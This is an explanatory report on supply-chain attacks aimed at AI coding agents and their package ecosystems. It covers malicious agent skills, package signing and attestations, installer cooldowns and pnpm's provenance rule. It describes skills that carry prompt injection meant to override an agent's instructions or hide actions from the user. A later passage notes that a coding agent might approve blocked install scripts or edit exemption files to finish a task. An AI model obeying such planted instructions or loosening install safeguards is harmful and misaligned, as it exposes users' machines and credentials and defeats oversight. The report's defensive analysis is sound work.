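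The most recent campaign, which the company AIR Security calls TrojanPony, began in July 2026 and was still active in late November. The attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), each contained a genuine updater from the text editor Notepad++ under a new name. When the updater started, it loaded the attacker's library from the same folder, and the library installed a password stealer. The updater's signature was still valid because the program had not been altered, so Windows users who checked it would have seen nothing wrong. One of the skills had passed three security audits displayed on skills.sh, and Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that it was still listed there.

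### Do malicious skills attack the machine or the model?

Most malicious skills carry out ordinary theft, and the model helps without detecting it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 157 skills they had confirmed as malicious. Of these, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code, and eight did both. One skill disguised as a calculator gave an attacker a command line on the user's machine. Another sent hidden copies of emails, as postmark-mcp had done.

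Snyk's researchers reached what looks like the opposite result. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, found malicious code patterns in all 76 of their confirmed skills and prompt injection (text that manipulates a model into doing what the attacker wants) in 91%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define prompt injection. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose, which would include a fake prerequisite, whereas Liu and colleagues put attempts to override the agent's rules in a separate category.

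Both studies found that a skill's text matters. Of the harmful features Liu and colleagues labelled, 84% were in SKILL.md files and under 9% were in scripts, where a conventional malware scanner would look.

### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from well under 1% to about 20%. The main estimates all date from January and February 2026.

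| Count | Skills examined | What counted as bad | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 listed on ClawHub | Malicious, in a researcher's judgement | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, by scanner | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub | At least one critical finding | 534 | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, by hand | The same 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by a person | 76 | 1.9% |
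| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two people | 157 | 0.16% |

Koi found a share of malicious skills about 75 times that found by Liu and colleagues, and much of the difference comes from where they looked. Koi studied ClawHub, an open marketplace, in the middle of an attack campaign. Liu and colleagues studied two sites that build their catalogues by crawling public GitHub repositories, where the many skills that people wrote for themselves make an attacker's uploads a smaller share of the total, so neither percentage describes agent skills in general.

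Koi and Snyk looked at the same marketplace within days of each other, but Koi confirmed more than four times as many malicious skills, most likely because it reviewed more. The skills in Koi's main campaign were nearly identical, so recognising one made the others easy to confirm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that Snyk's count of 76 is incomplete because they did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

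This leaves at least 458 skills with a critical finding that nobody had confirmed as malicious. Some were surely malware, but others may have come from honest authors who linked to a download on an obscure site. Snyk's scanner raised no critical alarms on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, which suggests that it rarely raises false alarms on well-kept skills but gives little idea of how often it is wrong about obscure ones on ClawHub.

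Liu and colleagues used a much stricter test. They searched the text and code of all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and watched for attempts to send these out or contact undisclosed addresses. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that triggered an alarm and agreed that 157 were malicious. The registries later removed all 157, which suggests that few were false positives.

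A test this strict also misses attacks. The researchers went back to 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged 1.9% of them, or about eight, to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that rate holds for all 4,130, the test missed around 80 malicious skills, which would bring the total to about 0.24% of the collection. The true figure could be higher, because most of the other skills in the sample contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test. The containers also ran Linux, so the test could easily have missed a fake prerequisite for Windows or Mac.

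Later work on a different collection found a rate of a similar order of magnitude. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector on Wild-Skills-150K, a set drawn from seven registries, and confirmed that 400 of the 620 skills it flagged were malicious. If the set contains about 150,000 skills, as its name suggests, the confirmed ones make up just under 0.3% of it.

All these figures count listings, and a single attacker can produce hundreds. Koi says its 341 skills came from four operations, one of which accounted for 98% of them. Liu and colleagues attribute 54% of their confirmed skills to one actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands. A rise in the count may therefore mean only that one attacker uploaded more skills.

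Second-hand figures add to the confusion. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's statement that the ClawHub campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry, but Koi's own updated count came to less than 8%. Eight hundred skills would be 20% of a registry of about 4,000, so the 20% figure may combine a later count of malicious skills with an earlier registry size. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeats Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malware. Snyk's technical report on its own scan finds hard-coded passwords or keys in 0.7% of ClawHub skills, but its article on the same scan for a wider audience gives 10.9%, which is the technical report's figure for suspicious downloads.

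### Why downloads are not victims

One family of cloned skills had 1.7 million installs on skills.sh, the largest number reported for any of these attacks. TechRadar notes that these are not unique users, and Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed. One person may install a skill on several machines or reinstall it many times. The clones also began as harmless copies, so some of the installs happened before they contained anything malicious. Attackers can also raise the number themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that download counts can be artificially inflated, and they saw many malicious skills with significant counts.

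The agent-framework attack is a rare case in which the later steps are visible. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week. If these were spread evenly, a little over 200 would have occurred during the 55 minutes in which PyPI offered a malicious version. The attacker was using a free webhook.site address, and Read confirmed that it captured at most 50 requests. The number of affected machines could be even lower, because the stealer ran every time Python started and one machine could have sent several requests. Still, a single request from a build machine might contain credentials for a company's entire cloud account.

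Counts of copies are also a poor measure of harm. AIR Security found that 487 public repositories still carried the TrojanPony files on 26 November, but 413 of these were forks, which are copies that GitHub makes when a user clicks a button. Another 20 were more worrying because they belonged to real developers and the attacker had added the files with a stolen GitHub token.

Removing a skill from a registry prevents new installations but leaves existing ones in place. After Vercel and Microsoft took down the cloned skills, everyone who had already installed one still had to find and delete it by hand.

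## How much agent software is signed?

A publisher's signature would have exposed the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, because the attacker could not have signed the altered files as Anthropic. Users install many agent frameworks and local MCP servers from npm and PyPI, so whether this software is signed depends largely on how easy those two registries make signing. npm introduced keyless signing in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

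### How a workflow signs a release

PyPI used to accept signatures made with long-lived keys but has disabled them. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* explains the keyless replacement, which the security company Trail of Bits helped to build. For a Python library that its developers publish from GitHub, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI, once and in advance, which repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
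2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, a short-lived signed message that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag.
3. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, along with the token, to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity and expires within minutes.
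4. The workflow computes a checksum of the package file, writes it into an attestation together with the file's name, signs the attestation and throws the private key away.
5. The signature goes into a public log, which anyone can search.
6. The workflow proves its identity to PyPI in the same way, receives a temporary upload credential, and uploads the file with its attestation. PyPI checks that the certificate names the registered workflow and publishes the attestation next to the file.

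Because the certificate is short-lived, someone who checks the signature a year later needs evidence that the certificate was valid at signing. The log entry supplies the time of signing. Maintainers can also search the log for signatures that somebody else made in their project's name.

Trusted publishing and keyless signing rely on the same workflow identity, but a project can have one without the other. Trusted publishing lets the registry decide whether to accept an upload, while keyless signing leaves a record that other people can check. According to npm's documentation, a trusted publisher on GitHub or GitLab produces an attestation automatically, but only for a public package from a public repository. Projects that publish through CircleCI, another build service, get no attestation.

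Setting up a trusted publisher also leaves the old ways of publishing open, a gap the axios attacker used. npm's documentation now describes the workflow as an addition to access tokens and manual uploads. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, had announced that npm "will only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized". To close part of the gap, a maintainer has to turn on a separate setting that disallows tokens. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, Santos-Grueiro found that 18 of 26 sampled packages with a trusted publisher had turned on the equivalent setting.

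npm has since added staged publishing, which holds an uploaded release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A workflow cannot approve its own upload, because npm requires a person to log in for that step. For trusted publishers that maintainers set up after 3 September 2026, staging is the default and direct publishing is an extra permission. Older setups keep working as before.

### What a valid attestation proves

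A valid attestation proves that a file hasn't changed since a particular workflow in a particular repository signed it. This assumes that GitHub identified the workflow correctly and that Sigstore issued the certificate for a genuine token. On PyPI, the standard attestation identifies the workflow that published the file, which is usually, but not necessarily, the one that built it.

Signed code can still be unsafe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that an MCP server's signature covers a hidden routine, or a dependency that the publisher has updated to a compromised version, along with the rest of the code. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the malicious one.

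An attestation is also no evidence that a project's maintainers intended a release. On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 of the Red Hat cloud services team's npm packages with a worm inside. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they used a compromised maintainer account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches of the repository, and the workflow then requested npm credentials and published the packages. The packages carried valid provenance. Red Hat's rules protecting the main branch didn't stop the attack because the attackers never touched that branch.

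npm's settings help to explain why this worked. A trusted publisher on GitHub consists of an owner, a repository, the filename of a workflow and, if the maintainer wants one, a GitHub environment, which can require a person's approval. There is no field for the branch, so a workflow with the right filename can qualify from anywhere in the repository. Sigstore's certificate does name the branch, and anyone who read it could have seen that the Red Hat releases came from an unusual place. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance from that September.

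The attestation records where the source code is, but someone has to rebuild the package to check whether the published file matches that code. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to automatically rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries. Their system rebuilt 72.4% of the npm packages with provenance, and 73.2% of those rebuilds matched the published package, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. An outsider could therefore confirm the contents of only about 53% of the npm packages with provenance.

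A failed match is weak evidence of tampering. Most of the mismatches that Solarin and colleagues analysed came from changed versions of build tools, files that the workflow generated, and edits that it made to the source. Some attestations also recorded the wrong commit (a saved state of the source code). Automated release tools often update the version number, commit the change and then publish, while the attestation records the earlier commit that triggered the workflow.

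According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, most package signing identifies who built a file but not which registry distributed it. If a company keeps an internal package called billing-tools on its own registry, an attacker can publish a different billing-tools on npm with a valid attestation from the attacker's own repository. The company would notice only if its installer checked for the expected repository or registry.

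### When a repository name changes hands

In 2026 researchers at Bloom Security found a flaw in how npm recognised repositories. Every GitHub repository has a name, made up of the owner and the project, and a permanent number. If the owner renames, transfers or deletes the repository, somebody else can often claim the old name but not the number. GitHub's identity tokens contain both, but npm compared only the name.

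According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only if the named repository had never published a version of the package. The exposed packages were those whose maintainers had registered a trusted publisher, never used it, and later given up the repository's name. An attacker could create a repository under that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and receive a credential to publish, without stealing anything. Bloom named the flaw SlugFest after "slug", developers' term for the combination of owner and project name.

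Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and notes that a release published this way has a valid attestation. The attestation would name the attacker's repository, but that repository has the same name as the one the maintainer registered, so a user who compared the names would have found nothing wrong.

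BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* credits the researcher Tal Skverer with disclosing the danger of recycled GitHub names in February 2025, five months before npm made trusted publishing generally available. GitHub later offered projects an identity that includes the permanent numbers. The first version separated the parts with a hyphen. Names can also contain hyphens, so an attacker could register a name that would produce an identity identical to a future victim's. GitHub switched the feature off about an hour after a report of the flaw in April 2026 and brought it back with a different separator.

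Bloom reported SlugFest on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July. Since the fix on 2 October, a new trusted publisher expires unless it publishes successfully within 48 hours, and its first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether these rules also apply to trusted publishers that had published a release before the fix, although The Hacker News' account implies that those were never vulnerable to the attack. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

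Bloom argues that agents extend the reach of flaws like this one. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The estimates come from a company that sells protection against such installs, and an exposed package is not necessarily malicious. Still, most people and agents would not think to check whether a maintainer had left a GitHub setup unfinished.

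### How many packages carry attestations

Published figures for 2025 and 2026 range from 2% to more than half, mainly because they have different denominators.

| Registry and date | What was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, 2025 | Uploads with an attestation | All uploads in the year | 17% |
| PyPI, 2025 | Files from trusted publishers | All files uploaded in the year | Over 20% |
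| npm, 2026 | Packages with keyless provenance | Popular packages with regular releases | 51.4% |
| npm, 2026 | Packages with keyless provenance | Random packages with regular releases | 25.9% |
| npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, 2026 | Packages whose latest release has an attestation or a similar record | All packages in the registry | 2.0% to 6.6% |

The first two rows come from PyPI (2025), which handled more than 3.9 million new files that year. At least 3% of uploads must have used trusted publishing without including an attestation, even if every attestation came through a trusted publisher. More than 50,000 projects had adopted trusted publishing by the end of 2025, up from 19,578 when attestations launched in late 2024. About a fifth of those 19,578 had registered a trusted publisher but never published through it, so counting registrations overstates use. SlugFest exposed unused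 registrations of this kind on npm.

Adoption among the most popular Python projects has also grown quickly. At the launch, Sigstore reported that just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded projects had published attestations. This understated adoption, because about two-thirds of the 360 had released nothing since the feature became available. Among those that had, the share was nearer 15%. In samples that Santos-Grueiro collected in September 2026, about 48% of popular PyPI packages and 26% of random ones had attestations, close to the npm figures in the table. However, the three samples of popular npm packages ranged from 39% to 60%, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of about half for popular packages.

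Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in roughly two and a half years. In one of the samples, 50.2% of the popular candidates met this condition but only 13.7% of the random ones did. This largely explains the low registry-wide figures of Solarin and colleagues. If about one package in seven releases that regularly, and a quarter of those have attestations, those attested packages alone make up about 3.5% of the whole registry. The two studies are compatible, and a developer who installs well-known, actively maintained packages will see attestations far more often than the registry-wide share suggests.

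Santos-Grueiro found keyless signatures, which tie a release to a workflow, on only 0.1% of the sampled Maven Central releases. A survey that also counted older kinds of signature would put both Maven Central and npm near 100%, because Maven Central requires publishers to sign every file and npm signs every release with its own key.

Projects with attestations also tend to be better run in other ways. Solarin and colleagues could confirm the contents of many more npm packages with provenance than without. When they ignored the provenance and worked out the source commit by other means, the share of those packages they could confirm fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from how the projects build and release their software. An attestation may therefore be a useful sign of a careful project even when nobody verifies it, at least until careless projects also get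 attestations by default.

Most projects that start publishing attestations continue to do so. Of 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples with attestations on stable releases, 19 later published a stable release without one. However, in August 2026, InfoQ (2026) described trusted and staged publishing on npm as opt-in and unevenly adopted.

### Frameworks, tool servers, skills and models

LiteLLM, the library that attackers hijacked in March 2026, had no attestations on its earlier releases. The project adopted them after the attack, but not consistently. Santos-Grueiro found 56 legitimate LiteLLM releases within 90 days of the attack that lacked attestations, although the project had begun using them by then. An installer that required attestations would have rejected these releases.

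For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 entries in the official MCP Registry in August 2026 and described signing and provenance attestation for MCP servers as "largely absent". That description is a judgement rather than a count, because the study's scanner looked for eight other kinds of weakness, such as servers that anyone on the network could use without logging in.

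A rough guess from the npm and PyPI figures is that 5% to 25% of MCP packages are signed, with a higher share among popular servers. About 59% of the servers in Kraishan's collection had only one listed version. If their packages are updated as rarely as the listings, they resemble the packages that pull the registry-wide shares down to a few percent. But every listing dates from September 2025 or later, when both npm and PyPI already offered trusted publishing, and new projects are more likely to start with it than old ones are to switch. Measuring the actual share would require querying the attestation records of the listed packages.

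That count would also leave out much of the registry. Around 36% of the version records list a remote address, sometimes alongside a package, and a package signature does not apply to a remote server.

People mostly copy skills from GitHub or a marketplace, without the upload step at which npm and PyPI produce attestations, so a publisher has to sign the skill folder separately, as NVIDIA does for its own skills. The signature shows whether someone else has changed the folder. It would be less useful against the cloned skills on skills.sh, because the attackers could have signed the clones under their own names, and users would have had to know which name to expect. It would also miss malware in fake prerequisites, which are outside the signed folder.

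Model files are easier to sign because they do not change between releases. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a method that lists a checksum for every file in a model and signs the list, either with a conventional key or through Sigstore. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also lets uploaders sign individual changes to a model's repository. With either method, a user who knows the publisher's identity can detect a file that someone swapped after signing. Neither method checks the training data, so a publisher who trained a model on poisoned data, knowingly or not, could still give it a valid signature.

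## Do installers check signatures, and would checking stop attacks?

A signature protects users only if something checks it before the software runs. For npm and PyPI packages, the natural place for this check is the installer, which downloads the package and puts it on the machine, but the standard installers for both registries skip the check.

### What happens when a signature is missing

npm has a separate command for checking signatures, npm audit signatures. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, developers have to install the packages before they can run it. The command returns an error if it finds an invalid signature or attestation. It also lists packages that lack the registry's own signature, which npm's *Verifying registry signatures* describes as a possible sign of an attack. By then the suspicious files are already on the machine, and until July 2026 their install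 scripts would normally have run too.

Python's installers are no stricter. A Python project's lockfile, which records the exact package versions it uses, can also name the expected signer of each package. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* reports that neither pip nor uv, a newer installer, checks those names before installing. Trail of Bits is building a plugin system for pip that would make such checks possible, but has not released it. For now, PyPI's *Consuming attestations* tells users to check a file by hand with another tool. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, has added its own signature to packages since 2019, but *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that installers do not enforce it by default either.

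Installers for agent software mostly don't enforce signatures. npx will launch an MCP server that has no attestation, and skills have no standard signature for an agent to check. Cursor's editor accepted altered copies of the Claude Code extension. The main exception is apt, which enforces the signature when a developer uses it to install Claude Code.

Installers have begun to enforce some rules that are cruder than signature checks. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them, and that it refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or a web address. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, disabled dependencies' install scripts eighteen months earlier, in January 2025, according to release dates Robert checked in the registry.

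| Installer | Release without its usual provenance | Cooldown | Dependencies' install scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Installs it | Off, but the user can set one | Need the user's approval |
| pnpm 11 and 12 | Installs it, unless the user turns on an extra rule | One day, with exceptions | Need the user's approval |
| pip 26.1 | Installs it | Off, but the user can set one | Source packages can run code when pip builds them |

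### Cooldowns in practice

Willison lists seven installers that added a cooldown option or improved an existing one between September 2025 and February 2026, starting with pnpm and Yarn and ending with npm. Yarn and pnpm have since made one day the default. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a support note for companies that run their own package servers, explains why newly published packages may fail to install for 24 hours. npm's cooldown is off until the user sets a number of days.

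pnpm's default is looser than it sounds. If no version old enough satisfies a request, pnpm installs the new one anyway and adds it to the project's list of exemptions, according to release notes reposted in NewReleases' *npm pnpm 11.1.3*. A user who explicitly sets the cooldown gets a strict version that refuses instead. Writing the default value of one day into the settings file therefore changes what pnpm does.

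Cooldowns also exist in the bots that propose updates to a project's dependencies. Renovate added one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, and projects that had already adopted a withdrawn release could no longer build. GitHub's bot, Dependabot, added one in July 2025 as a security measure. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,462 repositories among GitHub's 10,000 most-starred that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted a cooldown, most often of seven days, and none had dropped it entirely.

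Tanaka and colleagues could establish the reasons for 92 adoptions, and a warning from an automated checking tool prompted 43 of them. They excluded one repository whose configuration used "default" instead of Dependabot's "default-days", so its cooldown delayed nothing. Even a correct Dependabot cooldown covers only the updates that the bot proposes, not packages that a developer or an agent installs from the command line.

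### A rule that compares a release with its own past

Most packages have no provenance, so an installer that refused every package without it would be unusable today. In November 2025 pnpm introduced a rule that instead blocks a release if its evidence is weaker than the strongest evidence on any earlier release of the same package. pnpm ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, then those with provenance alone, then those with neither. Packages that have never had provenance install as before.

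The rule suits attacks like those on Nx and axios, where the attacker uploaded a release without the evidence that earlier releases carried. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* recommends it, but users have to switch it on. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that had it switched on by late September 2026. The search could not cover private repositories, so the real number is higher.

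To measure how often the rule makes installs fail, Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest version of 1,000 popular packages with it turned on in pnpm 10.29.3. Sixteen (1.6%) failed. In a random sample of 997 recently updated packages, 76 (7.6%) failed, and in a second sample a week later, 9.2% failed. The blocked release was usually a dependency rather than the package itself. All 16 popular packages that failed were tools for building, checking or testing JavaScript, so a developer who turned on the rule could well encounter one of these failures.

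Semver 6.3.1 caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. semver is a small library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a vulnerability in version 7.5.2, which had provenance. Many projects still used the older 6.x line, so in July a maintainer applied the fix there too and published it by hand as 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm compares releases in order of publication, so it compares 6.3.1 with the earlier 7.x releases and rejects it as a "possible package takeover". There is no newer 6.x release to use instead. Of the repositories that use the rule, 994 have exempted this exact version.

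One user suggested that pnpm compare 6.x releases only with other 6.x releases. A pnpm maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish to any release line, and the axios attack supports this. The attacker published axios 0.30.4 from the same account the maintainers had used for the legitimate 0.30.3. Neither version had provenance, so comparing only within the 0.30 line would have let both through.

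pnpm instead added an optional age cutoff, which exempts releases older than a chosen age from the rule. With any cutoff Santos-Grueiro tried, from one day to one year, every popular package installed. But the setting can cancel out the rule when a project also has a cooldown. If pnpm refuses everything younger than seven days and skips the check on everything older than seven days, it has nothing left to check except packages exempt from the cooldown. Of the 588 repositories that set both, 157 had made this mistake.

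Projects can avoid the false alarms by publishing backports through their usual workflow. In April 2026, uuid, a library that generates unique identifiers, fixed a vulnerability in three older release lines and published one of the fixes by hand. pnpm would have blocked only that one. Five days later the maintainers republished the fix through their trusted publisher, and it passed. Newer versions of pnpm can cause false alarms in another way, because they rank staged publishing highest. A project that stages one release has to stage every later one, or pnpm will refuse releases that the project's workflow published correctly.

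### Replaying twelve attacks

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026, in which someone used a maintainer's stolen token or account to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The attacks included 41 malicious releases. The registries have removed these releases, so Santos-Grueiro rebuilt their records from advisories and incident reports, put them back into each package's history and applied the rule. Two of the attacks were on PyPI, which pnpm doesn't support, so for those Santos-Grueiro applied the same logic to PyPI's attestations.

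In the replay, the rule blocks axios 1.14.1 because earlier releases had come from a trusted publisher and this one had no evidence at all. A strict one-day cooldown would also have blocked it, because npm removed the release about three hours after it appeared. The 41 replayed releases fall into three groups.

| Attacks | Malicious releases | Kept out by a strict one-day cooldown | Refused by the evidence rule |
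|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope, ua-parser-js, coa and rc, chalk and debug, @ctrl/tinycolor, posthog-node, LiteLLM and telnyx | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| ultralytics, Nx, axios | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| @rspack/core, eslint-config-prettier | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 17 |

The rule missed the 24 releases in the first row because their packages had never published any evidence to compare them with. Thirteen came out before npm offered provenance. The other 11 came out in 2025 and 2026, when their maintainers could have adopted it. The rule should therefore catch more attacks as more packages publish attestations.

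Together, the cooldown and the rule would have kept out all 41 releases. The rule's contribution is the weakest part of the data because it depends on the five releases of @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier, and in both attacks Santos-Grueiro inferred at least some of the missing provenance instead of finding it recorded. A longer cooldown of seven days would have kept out 40 of the 41 without the rule, and nobody knows when the remaining release was removed.

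The 12 attacks are well documented, which may make them unrepresentative, so Santos-Grueiro also examined every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026. Of the 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised, only 17.5% had earlier evidence for the rule to use. Two campaigns supplied about half of those, so the 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%. The rule would have refused at most 12% of the 4,229 malicious versions.

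Cooldowns did much better in this larger set. For 76% of the malicious versions, an advisory appeared within a day. npm often removes a release before the advisory comes out, so a strict one-day cooldown would probably have kept out more. On these figures, adding the evidence rule would raise the 76% to about 83%. Extending the cooldown to seven days instead would also raise it to 83%. The cooldown is the better choice for a user who wants only one setting, and it also works against attacks like the one on TanStack, where the malicious releases had the usual evidence.

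### How attackers could adapt

The rule checks only whether evidence exists, and an attacker can supply some. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 refused releases past the rule with the access they had. For 13 of them, provenance from any repository would have been enough, even one the attacker had just created. The other two were the axios releases, where the attacker held the account that controls the trusted publisher setting.

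An installer could counter this by comparing who signed each release. But the signing certificate also includes the branch or tag, and projects often use a new tag for each release. A check that compared the whole certificate would flag 76% of packages with at least two signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag would reduce this to 14%, but would miss an attack like the one on Red Hat's packages, where the unusual branch was the visible clue.

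Comparing the name of the publishing account would not have helped, because the attackers used accounts that had published before. The axios attacker had changed the account's email address, so a check on email addresses would have caught both axios releases. An attacker who knew about that check could leave the address unchanged.

Registries are in a better position than installers to refuse stolen tokens, because they can check how each uploader logged in. If the affected packages had accepted no uploads by token, the registries would have turned away 20 of the 41 malicious releases. A ban on tokens would not have stopped the other 21, which the attackers published from accounts they had taken over. npm is moving in this direction. GitHub expects that from around January 2027, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish directly and will only be able to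 upload a release for a person to approve.

An attacker can defeat a cooldown by staying undetected until it ends, as the event-stream and xz attackers did. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any practical cooldown would last.

### What if everyone waits?

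A common objection is that a cooldown works only because other people install the release first. If everyone waited a week, the malware would infect everyone at once when the week ended.

Security companies could keep finding attacks if every user waited, because they download and examine new packages themselves and don't have to install them on a machine that matters. pnpm names Socket, Snyk, Xygeni and Aikido as companies that detect compromised packages early, and an outside researcher quickly exposed the TanStack attack. Victims did discover some attacks, such as those on eslint-scope and ultralytics, and waiting would be a serious problem if they discovered most of them.

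Academic scans suggest that this work is feasible for a whole registry. *MalGuard* (2025), a detector for malicious Python packages, scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI in just over five weeks. It flagged 144, and people confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the false alarms were users' test uploads, and six were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 91,949 packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day for a person to dismiss. These figures don't show how many malicious packages the detectors missed. Malware that activates only in a particular victim's program, as in event-stream, is the most likely to get past them.

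Scanners also need people to act on their findings, and a cooldown gives those people time. *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* by Larson reports that the vast majority of malware on PyPI is detected and removed within hours of upload. Larson's earlier post, *Relative “Dependency Cooldowns” in pip v26.0 with crontab*, explains that removal sometimes requires a person to examine a report. The objection that cooldowns would fail if everyone waited therefore holds for attacks that only a victim would notice, but probably not for most of the attacks on record.

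### Security fixes arrive late too

A cooldown delays urgent repairs as well as malicious releases because it does not distinguish between them. For example, npm's `audit fix` command replaces packages that have known vulnerabilities. If the repaired version is too new for the cooldown, npm keeps the vulnerable one, prints a warning and reports failure, according to npm's documentation. The user then has to exempt the package or shorten the cooldown.

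For most vulnerabilities, delaying an update by a day or even a week makes little difference, because many projects take much longer to update anyway. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which many developers were unaware of security advisories or reluctant to act on them. The delay matters when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and then somebody has to notice the warning and make an exception.

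The evidence rule can delay fixes for longer than a cooldown does. A cooldown releases a fix after a few days, but under the evidence rule pnpm refuses semver 6.3.1 until the user exempts it or sets an age cutoff. Three of the ten backports that caused failed installs in Santos-Grueiro's tests fixed published vulnerabilities.

Overly broad exemptions can be dangerous. pnpm accepts an exemption for one exact version, such as semver 6.3.1, which leaves every other release under the rule, but 290 repositories exempt whole packages. If a user had exempted all of axios because pnpm refused the maintainers' 0.30.3, the attacker's 0.30.4 would also have passed. npm users can exempt packages from the cooldown only by name, so an exemption for one urgent fix covers every later release until they remove it.

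### When the agent does the installing

Bloom Security estimates, based on dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer. According to Adebayo, an agent installs between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day, depending on its type, and the average machine runs three agents. This gives roughly 27 to 108 packages a month, which is consistent with the estimate. For developers' machines, Bloom gives two to three direct installations a day, or at most about 90 a month, but also says that such machines can approach 350 a month. These figures would be consistent if the daily figure applied to each agent, since a developer's machine may run five or more. Bloom does not say how many of these installations a person would have made anyway.

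An agent normally uses the same installer as its user, with the same settings. This makes a cooldown attractive, because it works without the agent's cooperation and without anyone reviewing each package, but it is less reliable if the agent can change the settings. npm keeps its list of approved install scripts in package.json, a project file, and has a command for adding to it. pnpm keeps its exemptions in a project file too. A coding agent usually has permission to edit such files, and when an install fails, approving the blocked script may look like the quickest way to finish the task. To prevent this, a company would have to enforce the rule somewhere the agent cannot write, such as the company's own package server.

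*ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checkpoint outside the agent, an open-source program that holds any external software new to a machine until a policy determines what that software may do. The policy can allow limited use, such as downloading a package without opening it, building it without network access, or testing it without access to passwords and keys. The program records each decision, so a company that later learns a release was malicious can look up where it went.

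Taylor and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a checkpoint that slows them down, so they measured ZitPit's speed. For already approved software, it responded in 13 to 44 milliseconds, compared with 433 to 1,062 for the public source. The test covered only the step in which Git, the standard tool for sharing source code, requests a list of versions from a repository. ZitPit's support for npm and PyPI, the registries in most of the attacks above, was only planned. The design also depends on every download passing through the checkpoint, and the authors list several that could escape it, including files a user downloads with a browser.

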